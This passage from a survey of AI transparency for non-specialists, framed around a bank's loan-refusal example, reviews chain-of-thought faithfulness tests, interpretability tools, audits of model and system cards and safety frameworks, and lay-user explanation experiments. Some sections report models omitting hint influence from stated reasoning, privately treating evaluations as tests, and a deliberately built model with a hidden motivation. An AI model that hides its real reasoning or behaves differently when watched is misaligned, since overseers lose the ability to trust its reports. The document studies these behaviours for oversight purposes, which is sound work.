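Later in 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported lower figures, which Young (2026) compares with his own in *Lie to Me*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Chen's team used six kinds of hint and added graduate-level science questions, so differences between the tests probably explain more of the gap between 59% and 39% for DeepSeek-R1 than the model does. They also found that unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than faithful ones, so a non-specialist who reasonably took a long, careful argument as a good sign could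 have been misled in these tests.

Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. The models acknowledged the hints between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. A model's training method predicted this rate better than its size did. The rate also varied with the kind of hint. Across all the models, it was 53.9% when the hint was somebody else's opinion, a situation similar to a loan officer telling the system what he thinks before asking for its view.

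The percentages are less precise than they look, because they depend on a judgment about whether a vague passage counts as acknowledging the hint. In related work, Young applied three automatic judging methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the resulting rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

Young also searched for words acknowledging the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only about 28.6% of the final answers. He suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress it in what they tell the user. He may be right, but a word search can't establish this, and final answers also omit much of the reasoning for brevity. Whatever the reason, a customer who sees only the final answer gets a much less faithful account than an engineer who can also read the chain of thought.

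Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a model that mentions every planted hint could still misdescribe the rest of its reasoning. Chua and Evans acknowledge that the test measures one aspect of faithfulness, which is whether a model can describe the influence of a cue. The test is still well suited to ethical questions. An auditor could give the bank's language model the same file twice, changing only the postcode. If the recommendation changed and the chain of thought mentioned only income, the auditor would know that the written reasons left out something that matters to the applicant.

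Young cites work by Baker and colleagues, who argued that an incomplete chain of thought may still reveal a good deal of unwanted behaviour, even if it doesn't exactly match the model's computation. That can make it useful to a developer who is looking for problems across thousands of outputs and can tolerate some misses, but the applicant needs the reasons for one decision.

Newer models may be leaving a less complete record of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He adds that OpenAI has found it harder to catch problems by reading GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought than by reading that of its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither report repeats the hint test, and the 2025 figures don't show how faithful these newer models are.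 But a model that needs to write down less of its reasoning gives outsiders less to read, even if everything it writes is true.

### Turning internal activity into diagrams and text

If the model's own account is unreliable, researchers can try to read the computation directly. In late 2025, the front page of the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish, included this remark about large language models: "nobody really knows how they work internally". The researchers had by then made some progress on individual outputs.

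In March 2025 researchers at Anthropic published a method that produces attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how a model arrived at a particular output. They first train a substitute for parts of the model, made of many components, each of which tends to become active for one recognisable thing, such as Texas. They run a prompt through the substitute and note which components become active. They calculate how much each active component contributed to later ones and to the output, drop the weak links, and draw the rest as boxes and arrows. People label each box by looking at the texts that activate its component. Finally, the researchers suppress or replace a component in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

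One of their prompts asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had a route from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas components with California ones, the model answered Sacramento, which is good evidence that it had used the state to find the capital. Another prompt asked for 36 + 59. In the graph, one route estimated the sum and another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, the model described the method taught in schools, carrying the 1. That method is correct and the explanation was clear, but it did not describe what the model had done.

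The researchers got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The substitute also imitates the original model imperfectly, so a graph can describe the substitute accurately but be wrong about the model. A non-specialist could understand little of such a graph. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026) acknowledges that only trained researchers can interpret the output of such tools, and presents a method that produces ordinary text instead.

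While a language model works on a passage, each layer produces a long list of numbers called an activation. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) translates an activation into words and checks the translation by trying to reverse it:

1. One copy of the language model reads some text, and the researchers record an activation from inside it.
2. A second copy, the verbalizer, takes that list of numbers and writes a short description in words.
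3. A third copy, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the original list.
4. The training procedure measures how close the rebuilt list is to the original and adjusts the verbalizer and the reconstructor to bring them closer.

The descriptions become informative after training on many activations. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet, they showed that it had settled on "rabbit" as the rhyme before the end of the line. They can also include things the model never writes. In a test of whether Claude would do something destructive while programming, such as deleting important files, the descriptions indicated 16% of the time that it was treating the situation as a test, although Claude never wrote this in its reasoning. In ordinary use, the figure was below 1%.

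In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found that the descriptions can include a user's gender or occupation when the model could infer it from context. This matters for fairness because, if the bank deleted gender from its loan files, an NLA might reveal that the bank's language model had inferred it anyway.

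Anthropic also tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 built to be investigated. Researchers had trained it to have one hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. An auditor with an NLA, but without the training data, usually failed to identify the motivation. It succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% with other tools.

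Readable descriptions can be false, because the training procedure rewards a description for helping the reconstructor rebuild the numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that it does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful, or even interpretable. A false detail can survive if it helps the reconstructor get roughly the right numbers. Anthropic gives the example of a description that wrongly attributed the words "Wearing my white jacket" to a passage. Mentioning a jacket might still help to rebuild an activation related to clothes. The verbalizer is also a language model, and language models readily produce fluent sentences with invented details.

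A false statement about the model's reasoning is much harder to catch than a false detail about the passage, such as the jacket, which anyone can check by rereading. There is no original text to compare the reasoning with, so Anthropic's researchers look for themes that recur across many descriptions and try to confirm them with other methods. That is sensible for research, but it means a bank could not responsibly quote a single description to an applicant.

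Even a true description covers only what the model represents at one point, which is less than the applicant wants to know. NLAs do not explain the computation from one layer to a later one, so Hao proposes a variant of the method in *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers*. The same limit applies to the J-lens, a tool for reading out the concepts a model represents partway through, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) have refined in *Circuits Updates*. Suppose a description of the bank's model reads "applicant probably a recent immigrant". This may have had no effect on the decision, or it may be why the model refused her. To find out, somebody has to change that part of the activation, or the file itself, and see whether the decision changes.

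### Whether a complete account is within reach

Researchers disagree about how close they are to fully understanding these models. Lindsey's update of 3 December 2026 reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-standing main aim of breaking models down into understandable parts and describing how the parts work together. Over the past year, the team has turned towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within about 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model does not mention and tracing its causes. It has also begun to study models at other levels of abstraction. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith and seven colleagues, describes that change as a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems.

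Two leading teams have stopped treating full understanding as their main job. Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency, rather than full understanding being out of reach. Chains of thought may be becoming less informative, and Anthropic has had to investigate real incidents in which its models misbehaved. He also lists "legible public communication about the causes of misalignment" as a need, so explaining failures to outsiders is now part of the argument for the research. For that purpose, a partial explanation that passes independent checks may be more useful than a complete one ten years later.

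Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, reached a far more hopeful conclusion in October 2026. Researchers had long believed that most neurons, the units in a neural network, could not be understood one at a time. One well-known neuron in an image model responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated ideas into the same ones. Researchers would then need a second model to untangle the network before they could study it, which is what the substitute model behind an attribution graph does.

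In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that he and others misread the evidence. He had once found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, the image model behind much of the early work. When he added ordinary design improvements from later networks, keeping the size and training data the same, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. When he made the network smaller, its neurons became less specific, so that one might cover many kinds of car, but they did not start to mix unrelated things.

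He reports something similar for language models. In 2023 an OpenAI project that he had started could interpret about 1.7% of neurons, even by its most generous measure. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a Chinese language model, his team counted each neuron's positive and negative responses separately. They estimate that about 90% have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Many apparent oddities can be explained by how the neuron developed. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

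This is consistent with the work of Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, who could describe hardly any individual weights in ordinary models. A neuron combines many weights, and it may have a recognisable job even if none of them does. Other work supports parts of Cammarata's case. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that describing a computation with neurons takes no more active parts than describing it with one of the usual untangling models. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used single neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword searches, though usually worse than detectors trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in modified models.

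Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis and warns that the 90% figure depends on what counts as a single job. The work has also attracted commercial interest, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports on OpenAI's talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership. The pseudonymous researcher testingthewaters (2026) raises a more substantial doubt in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asking what texts Goodfire used. Descriptions that fit familiar material may fail on nonsense, malicious requests or patterns that the model has to learn on the spot. People most need an explanation when a model does something unexpected, so inputs like these seem the right test to ask for. The researcher also suggests checking whether the description predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the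 prompt alone would.

Cammarata may well be right about most neurons, and that would be a considerable advance, but the applicant would still not have a reason for the refusal. Suppose the bank's network has one neuron that responds to low incomes and another that responds to flagged postcodes. When active, each sends a 1 to a third neuron, which triggers a refusal if it becomes active. The bank has model A if the third neuron becomes active when its inputs add up to 2, and model B if it becomes active at 1. Even with correct labels on the first two neurons, the engineer has to look at how the third combines their signals to tell which model the bank has.

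This takes a minute with three neurons. A single answer from a language model may depend on thousands of neurons across many layers, and Shone and Dunlap report that even individual facts are spread over many neurons. The engineers might use something like Arora and colleagues' method for tracing such combinations to find out how the postcode affects the decision. They would still need to confirm what they find by changing the postcode and running the model again. For now, the result of that second run is the most reliable information the bank can give the applicant about her postcode.

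## Audits of what developers publish

The rejected loan applicant cannot rerun the bank's model with a different postcode, so at most she can read what the bank or the model's supplier has published about it. Since 2018, several standard formats for such documents have spread through the AI industry. Researchers now collect these documents, sometimes thousands at a time, and count what developers include and omit.

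### From datasheets to system cards

In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed that people who assemble data for machine learning publish a datasheet for each dataset, as capacitor makers do with the test results and recommended uses of each component. Their questions fall into seven groups: the reasons for making the dataset, its composition, how its creators collected it, how they cleaned and labelled it, its uses, its distribution and its maintenance. A bank that wrote a datasheet for its past loans would state which groups of borrowers the records identify and in what proportions. An auditor could then check whether the records used to train the scoring model included many recent immigrants.

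"Datasheets for Datasets" was meant mainly for people who make and use datasets. Gebru and colleagues hoped the creators would think about their answers while they could still change the data, so they worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers and did not want software to fill in the responses.

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, extended the idea to models. A model card is a document in which a developer describes a model, with its uses, test results and known risks. They intended it to take up one or two pages, in nine sections. One of their examples describes a model that detects smiles in photographs:

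| Section | What the developer states | In the smile detector's card |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Who built the model, when, which version and type, and where to send questions | Google and the University of Toronto, 2018, version 1 |
| Intended use | Suitable purposes and users, and uses to avoid | Finding smiling photos, but not judging emotions |
| Factors | Groups and conditions that may affect performance | Age and gender; the data have no labels for skin type |
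| Metrics | How the developer measures errors, and with what uncertainty | How often the model misses a smile or reports a false one |
| Evaluation data | What data the developer tested the model on, and why | Photographs of celebrities |
| Training data | The same for training, or at least an outline | Other photographs from the same collection |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and each combination of groups | Reports of smiles are much less reliable for older men |
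| Ethical considerations | Possible harms, who might suffer them, how likely and how bad | The faces belong to public figures |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining gaps and further tests | Covers only two genders and omits skin type |

Combinations of groups matter because results reported separately for each group can hide discrimination against people who belong to more than one. Mitchell and colleagues describe a failed 1976 lawsuit that accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges reasoned that the company could not have done so because it employed many women as secretaries and many Black people in its factories, but the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men.

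In principle, a completed card would give the applicant most of what she needs to know about an ethical issue. The developer must identify who could be harmed and how likely the harm is, or admit that it doesn't know, and give an address for questions. Mitchell and colleagues list affected people among the intended readers and expect some of them to use cards to seek a remedy. But the smile detector's card gives its results as false discovery rates with 95% confidence intervals from "bootstrap resampling", which few affected people could understand without help.

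Mitchell and colleagues also warn that a model card's accuracy depends on its author's honesty, and they doubt that standard formats will soon prevent misleading cards. This limits every audit that counts completed sections, because a completed section can still be inaccurate.

A system card describes a whole AI product, including the safeguards around the model. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) credits Meta with formalising the idea, on the grounds that risk depends on the product and not on the model alone. For example, a 2026 system card from Anthropic covers one language model released in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology, while Claude Mythos 5 lacks the relevant safeguards and is available only to a few trusted partners. A card about the model alone would leave out the safeguards,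 which are the difference between the two forms that matters most to the public.

Companies use the formats differently. Meta has published 22 system cards on how Facebook and Instagram choose what to show people, and aimed to make them readable for general users. OpenAI and Anthropic write theirs largely about safety tests. Companies also use the terms "model card" and "system card" loosely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists a correction that changes "model card" to "system card" on one page, but another correction in the same list still calls the previous model's document a model card.

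### What developers write about and what they omit

Most audits use Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and attach a card to each. The largest, by Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, covered the 74,970 models on the site in October 2022. Fewer than half had a card, although those that did accounted for about 90% of downloads. The researchers ran a program over the 32,111 cards that looked for keywords belonging to each section:

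| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most-downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

The average model card had 191 words. Developers mostly wrote about how they had trained the model, which helps other developers. Only about one in six wrote about limitations, the section where an outsider would look for possible harm. Those who reported test results tended to give one overall figure instead of a figure for each group, although reporting by group was the main purpose of the original proposal for model cards.

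Developers may also complete a section with little thought. About 85% of the sections on environmental impact matched the template of a tool that writes part of the card automatically. This is better than nothing, since the tool reports the carbon emissions from training, but Gebru and colleagues had opposed automation because it reduces the thought developers put in.

Liang and colleagues then wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation and compared them with 92 similar models they left unchanged. Over the next three weeks, downloads of the 42 models rose moderately relative to the other 92. Developers therefore have a selfish reason to write cards. The increase does not show that anyone read about the models' limitations or chose more wisely as a result.

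This audit is now mainly of historical interest, because the number of models on Hugging Face has grown enormously. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, December 2025) examined 100 cards and graded each topic as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. Over 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, its test scores and the computing power it needed. About 60% covered uses to avoid, about 60% covered bias, and only about 20% covered interpretability. Developers often mentioned limitations but rarely described them in depth.

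These figures look much better than those from 2022, but they do not establish a trend. The sample is far smaller, and a topic counted as present even if the developer wrote only one vague sentence about it. The missing guidance on uses is probably the most serious gap for non-specialists. An official deciding whether to allow a system may not follow its test scores, but can understand "do not use this model to decide who gets credit" without technical training.

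Mamirov and colleagues also found 947 different section names in the documents, including 97 for usage information. A journalist comparing two models would often have to read both cards in full to be sure that a topic was missing.

A bank is quite likely to build on a model that someone else made, so the cards of widely reused models matter to people who never visit Hugging Face. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, studied the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models in January 2026. The weights of these models are public, so anyone can download and adapt them. The researchers searched the documentation for words connected with safety and checked it for licences and rules about use:

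- **Model card.** 99.6% of the models had one.
- **Licence.** 85.0% stated one.
- **Safety information.** 75.2% had fields specifically about safety.
- **Acceptable use policy.** 21.2% had one, meaning rules about what people may not do with the model.

The near-universal cards are real progress, but a developer can pass a test that counts words by writing that the model "may generate harmful content". Chae and colleagues complain that many safety sections consist of such disclaimers, with no account of what the developer tested or when the safeguards fail. Developers also rarely disclose in any standard way whether they trained a model on another model's output. A bank that adapts such a model therefore cannot explain to an applicant where the model's behavior came from, because the bank does not know.

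Chae and colleagues found that the number of safety-related words in a card depended heavily on the developer and had almost nothing to do with how often people downloaded the model, but they looked only at differences within the top 500 models. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 66,909 models, compared the top tenth with the bottom four-fifths and found longer cards on the more popular models. The two results are compatible. Very obscure models tend to have thin cards, but among the famous ones, greater popularity does not lead developers to write more about safety.

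Test scores are hard to use even when developers publish them. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models in *EVALUATION CARDS*. In 96.5% of cases, at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test was missing. For 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a test, only one organisation had reported a result, so readers had nothing to check it against. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed noticeably about half the time. A non-specialist cannot see these problems in a table of scores.

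All these audits cover models that developers chose to publish. If the bank's staff built its scoring model for internal use, these audits would not normally cover it.

### Scoring companies on 100 indicators

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies instead of documents. It covers developers of foundation models, the large models on which chatbots and many other products are built. Researchers at Stanford and other universities wrote 100 indicators, each with a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a sufficient disclosure. A company's score is the number of indicators it satisfies. The indicators cover what goes into building a model, such as training data and computing power, as well as the model's properties, risks, distribution and effects on society. The team sends companies their scores and lets them respond before publication.

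The third edition, which Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, appeared in December 2025:

| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Where the information came from | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | Original | Public sources, gathered by the researchers | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | Original | Reports from the companies, with some new disclosures | 58 | 85 |
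| 2025 | 13 | Revised | Reports from seven companies; the researchers gathered the rest | 40.69 | 95 |

The average scores for 2024 and 2025 are not directly comparable, so the fall between them does not by itself show that companies became much more secretive. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers rewrote the indicators and made several of them harder to satisfy. They also scored four companies for the first time, and all four did badly. Without them, the 2025 average would be about 49. An earlier change of method had also raised the 2024 average by letting companies earn points for new information they included in their reports to the index.

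Some of the decline is real, though. The share of companies contacted by the researchers that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) adds that Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model, and that Google was so late with its documents for Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers questioned the company.

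The differences between companies are more informative than the average score. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Only IBM gave enough detail for outside researchers to reproduce its training data. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored far higher than those that sell to consumers, perhaps because business customers, unlike members of the public, can refuse to sign a contract until they get answers.

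Publishing a model's weights did not guarantee a good score either. DeepSeek and Alibaba both do so, and they scored 32 and 26.

The index gives equal credit for each indicator, regardless of who can use the information. A company can earn points for disclosing the size of its training data and its energy use, which matter to specialists and regulators but would not help the loan applicant. The original indicators rightly included whether a company described its model's risks in a way that laypeople could follow, but AI researchers made that judgment.

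### Changes that nobody announced

Companies revise the documents they publish, so an outsider who has read one only once may be wrong about what the company now promises. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) examined how well companies tell readers about changes to their safety frameworks, in which developers of the most capable models commit to testing for catastrophic dangers and set out what they will do if they find any.

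Zhu collected every public version he could find from 12 developers, seven of which had published more than one. He then compared successive versions:

1. He listed the commitments in the older version and found what had become of each in the newer one. This gave 710 cases across 12 pairs of versions.
2. He decided whether each change was material, for example because it altered a threshold, narrowed the scope or turned "must" into "may".
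3. He checked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision would have learned of the change.

The eight pairs that came with such an account contained 392 material changes. For 64% of these changes, a reader of the account would not have learned that the particular commitment had changed and in which direction. The figure falls to 30% if a general remark about that type of commitment is counted as enough. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

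Three-quarters of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. By the strict standard, developers did not announce 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. In one case, Google DeepMind had set a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, with a doubling of 2020–2024 rates as an example. The new version mentions only "historical rates", and the company announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

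The exact percentages call for some caution because language models did much of the coding, Zhu settled the disputed cases himself, and no second person coded independently. The models were versions of Claude, which is made by Anthropic, one of the companies in the study. Two other Claude models that repeated part of the work agreed closely on which changes were material but less well on which ones the companies had announced. On that sample, their strict figures were 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58%, so the main finding does not depend on one coder. Zhu does not claim that companies hid the changes deliberately. The people who write an announcement may be more interested in what they have added.

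The remedy would take little work. Zhu wants developers to list each material change and its direction, and a marked-up copy of the old text would mostly meet that request. Anthropic already publishes one for most of its revisions, but not for the largest, in which 58 of 86 material changes went unannounced by the strict standard. A marked-up copy is useful to auditors and patient journalists, but voters would still need someone to tell them which changes matter.

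### From two pages to two hundred

Mitchell and colleagues imagined a card of one or two pages. In September 2026, Campsie, Hall and wisdom collected 22 recent model and system cards in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* and found that the system cards averaged about 30,700 words. That is about 160 times the average length in Liang and colleagues' audit, and takes about two hours to read. Anthropic's were the longest on average. Its April 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.7 has 232 pages, according to the blogger plzai's *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*.

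Companies also publish other long documents alongside the cards, such as Anthropic's 186-page risk report of August 2026. The blogger thezvi, who reviews such documents in great detail, wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was grateful for it and thought the company had disclosed a good deal that it could have kept to itself, some of it alarming. He also called the report "a rough one to fully get through" and apologised in advance for misreading any of it. If a specialist has this much trouble, most officials have little hope of finishing the report, and loan applicants have even less.

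These cards are long partly because the newest models can do far more than detect smiles, and a company that tests for many dangers needs space to report the results. But Ananny and Crawford warned about important records being hidden among many others, and this can happen even if nobody intends it. A reader can miss the one fact that matters to them if it is on page 140, just as they would if a short card left it out.

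Campsie and colleagues tried to condense the documents into something the size of a Pokémon card. The companion website, Free Systems' *Model Cards*, has 28 cards. The one for GPT-6 Astra reduces about 28,000 words to a few scores and short descriptions, including a comment that the model's tests on business processes "still leave substantial work unfinished". This is much easier to read, but someone outside the company had to decide what to keep. The cards are also hard to compare because companies choose different tests and run even the same test under different conditions.

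Page counts are a poor measure of how well a document communicates. Two hundred pages with a clear summary may help a non-specialist more than two pages of unexplained error rates. Audits can show that a developer disclosed a risk, but not whether anyone noticed the disclosure, understood it or acted on it. Finding that out requires studies of people, such as surveys of how many users have heard of model cards and experiments in which readers try to use them.

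### Writing for a particular reader

*AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, by Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), proposes that companies begin with the reader. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which has drafted recommendations on what companies should disclose, and Allison-Hope is a consultant whose clients include Partnership on AI. Both have long experience of company reporting on issues such as climate change and human rights, and they borrow three ideas from that reporting.

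The first is to decide who a report is for and what decisions those readers face. Investors choose where to put money, governments make and enforce rules, and campaigners try to protect the people affected, so no single document will suit them all. The second is to include everything material. In financial reporting, information is material if omitting, misstating or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence the main readers' decisions. The last is to publish regularly and in a consistent format, so that readers can compare companies and years.

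The materiality test is the most useful of these because it covers burying a fact as well as omitting it. It also gives a company a principled reason to leave things out. If the bank wrote a page to help rejected applicants decide whether to contest the refusal, the rate at which its reviewers overturn refusals would be material, and so would evidence that the model underrates recent immigrants. The page could omit the number of layers in the model, which would not be material.

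However, Allison-Hope and Wallace write mainly about investors, governments, campaigners and researchers. They recognise that individual users need something different, but their organisation's draft recommendations cover companies' financial, sustainability and other public reports. The proposal does not require companies to write for the applicant, and most would more naturally write for investors. Companies can also decide what information is material to the audience they choose.

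Reuel and colleagues' website presents the same test results in one mode for researchers and another for policy readers, with warnings where details are missing or only the developer has reported a score. Their interviews with 12 specialists and policymakers confirmed that different readers need different information. Offering two modes avoids the need to write separate reports, but it leaves out people who are subject to an AI system's decisions.

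A model card that OpenAI published in November 2026 shows what a developer can do with a narrow subject and a well-defined audience. It describes a model that estimates whether a new image shows child sexual abuse. Online platforms and investigators use such models to find material that nobody has yet identified, but developers had published very little about how well they work. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) welcomed the card in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety and Transparency*. Their co-author Margaret Mitchell led the original proposal for model cards.

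OpenAI was praised for reporting results by age, race and sex and for describing the model's limitations. The main signal detected about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. A lay reader needs no knowledge of the model to understand that it missed nearly four in ten images in the first group and at most about one in six in any other. If the test images resemble real ones, abuse of Black children is more likely to go unnoticed.

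The specialists who run these systems can act on the figures by lowering the score at which the model flags an image or by sending more images to human reviewers. OpenAI can investigate the cause, although it depends partly on other organisations for its data. The praise comes from experts, and nobody has reported whether parents or legislators understood the card. But the card identifies a group at risk and quantifies that risk, unlike most cards in the larger audits.

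Rodriguez and colleagues think that fear of criticism and legal liability discourages other companies from publishing figures like OpenAI's. The fear is understandable because OpenAI's classifier is now publicly associated with a racial gap, while its competitors, which publish no such figures, may have larger gaps.

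## Experiments on explaining single decisions to lay people

Researchers can find out whether lay people understand an explanation by showing it to one group, showing another group something different, and comparing how the groups do. The answer depends on whether they measure perceived understanding, which is how well people say they understand a system, or tested understanding, which is how well they answer questions about it or predict its behaviour. Some experiments instead record what people do with the system's advice, including over-reliance, which means following the advice when it is wrong. The loan applicant needs tested understanding to contest the decision or make plans, while a bank that mainly wants fewer complaints could be content with perceived understanding.

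### Earlier findings

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein et al., 2018) reports four experiments, with 3,800 participants, that tested whether people work better with a model when they can see how it works. Participants estimated the sale prices of New York apartments with advice from a model that multiplied each feature of an apartment by a fixed number and added up the results. Some saw these numbers, and others saw only the predicted price. The model used two features for some participants and eight for others, but its predictions were the same for everybody, so any difference between the groups came from the presentation.

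Participants who could see how the two-feature model worked were the best at guessing its predictions, so clarity improved understanding on this test. It did not significantly change how closely participants followed the model, although the model's estimates were better than theirs. Two of the apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high. Participants who could see how the model worked were less likely to correct these errors than those who could not.

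The likely reason is that the numbers drew attention away from the apartment itself. In the last experiment, some participants also got a note pointing out the unusual apartments, and the disadvantage of the clear model almost disappeared. A loan officer who sees every detail of a scoring formula could miss an odd file in the same way, and a simple flag might help more than the formula.

Other early studies had reported that explanations made people's decisions more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the AI in these studies was much more accurate than the people. In one study, people judging whether hotel reviews were deceptive were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Anything that persuades people to follow such a system will raise their accuracy, whether or not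 they understand it.

Bansal and colleagues chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as the 1,626 participants. The participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a written argument.

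People working with the AI did better than people alone or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve their performance. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains when it was right were offset by losses when it was wrong. Also explaining the alternative answer whenever the AI was unsure did not significantly improve decisions either. The study measured decisions rather than understanding, but the explanations seem to have worked largely by persuading people to accept the AI's answer.

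An applicant may also care whether the decision was just. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments that asked people how just they found various automated decisions, with explanations in different styles. The style mattered mainly when the same person saw several of them. People who saw the same style each time reacted more to the circumstances of the decision. A real applicant gets one letter, so the bank's choice of style may affect her sense of justice less than a side-by-side comparison would suggest. The experiments also measured only perception, and people can find a decision just when it is not.

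### Conclusions that a chart does not support

A true explanation can mislead people who think it answers a question it doesn't address. To study this, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, first interviewed nine people who had applied for credit cards and had no formal training in machine learning.

The participants considered an invented customer, Alex, who wanted a higher credit limit. A neural network had given him a score of 31 out of 100, when he needed 50, based on six facts such as how often he paid on time and how much of his available credit he had already used. The participants saw three charts, one at a time: a feature attribution, a counterfactual explanation, and a set of curves showing how the score would change if one fact changed and the others stayed the same. For each chart, they answered four questions, only some of which could be answered from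 the chart. They generally read the charts correctly, but when a chart did not contain the answer, they seldom noticed and made up a rule for getting one.

One participant, P1, used the attribution chart to work out how Alex's circumstances should change. Three facts had lowered his score, and P1 reasoned that they "contributed negatively, so their values were low and we need to increase them". The chart was accurate, but it showed only how far each fact had moved Alex's score from a baseline based on an average applicant. A fact can also lower a score because its value is too high. If Alex had used 90% of his available credit, following P1's reasoning would mean borrowing more.

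Later P1 saw another chart, ranking the facts by importance across all applicants, and found it "very confusing" that the order was different. P1 had apparently thought Alex's chart described how the model treats everyone.

Xuan and colleagues did not ask about fairness, but P1's assumption could easily mislead somebody about it. Take the bank's model B, which refuses anyone who has a low income or a flagged postcode. A woman with a low income and an unflagged postcode gets a chart that compares her with an approved applicant who has a normal income and an unflagged postcode. The chart attributes 100% of the refusal to her income and 0% to her postcode, which is correct for her case. If she makes the same assumption as P1, she will conclude that the bank ignores postcodes, when it refuses everybody from the flagged ones. She could then tell a reporter in good faith that she had seen the bank's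 reasons and that postcodes were not among them.

More information did not reliably correct such mistakes. When participants saw all three charts together, they tended to rely on a favourite and look to the others for confirmation. The researchers then gave them a chatbot that answered each question with the appropriate chart. This made the right information easier to find, but people often kept their first interpretation because the chatbot never told them what was wrong with it.

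Xuan and colleagues therefore built a chatbot, Explanation Navigator, that deals with the misreading first. A language model works out what the user wants to know and checks it against a written description of what each kind of chart can show. If the current chart can't answer the question, the chatbot explains why and offers one that can. Ordinary software calculates the charts, which reduces the risk of invented figures.

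The researchers tested the Navigator online with 316 people, most of whom reported little familiarity with AI. Each participant studied either attribution charts or curves for two applicants. About a third had only the chart and a short note on what it showed. Another third could also question a chatbot that pointed out the chart's limits, and the rest had the full Navigator. Then, without the chatbot, everyone answered ten questions about two new applicants. The correct answer to six of these was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table gives the share of those six that people got right.

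| Help while studying the chart | Attribution chart | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| Short note only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
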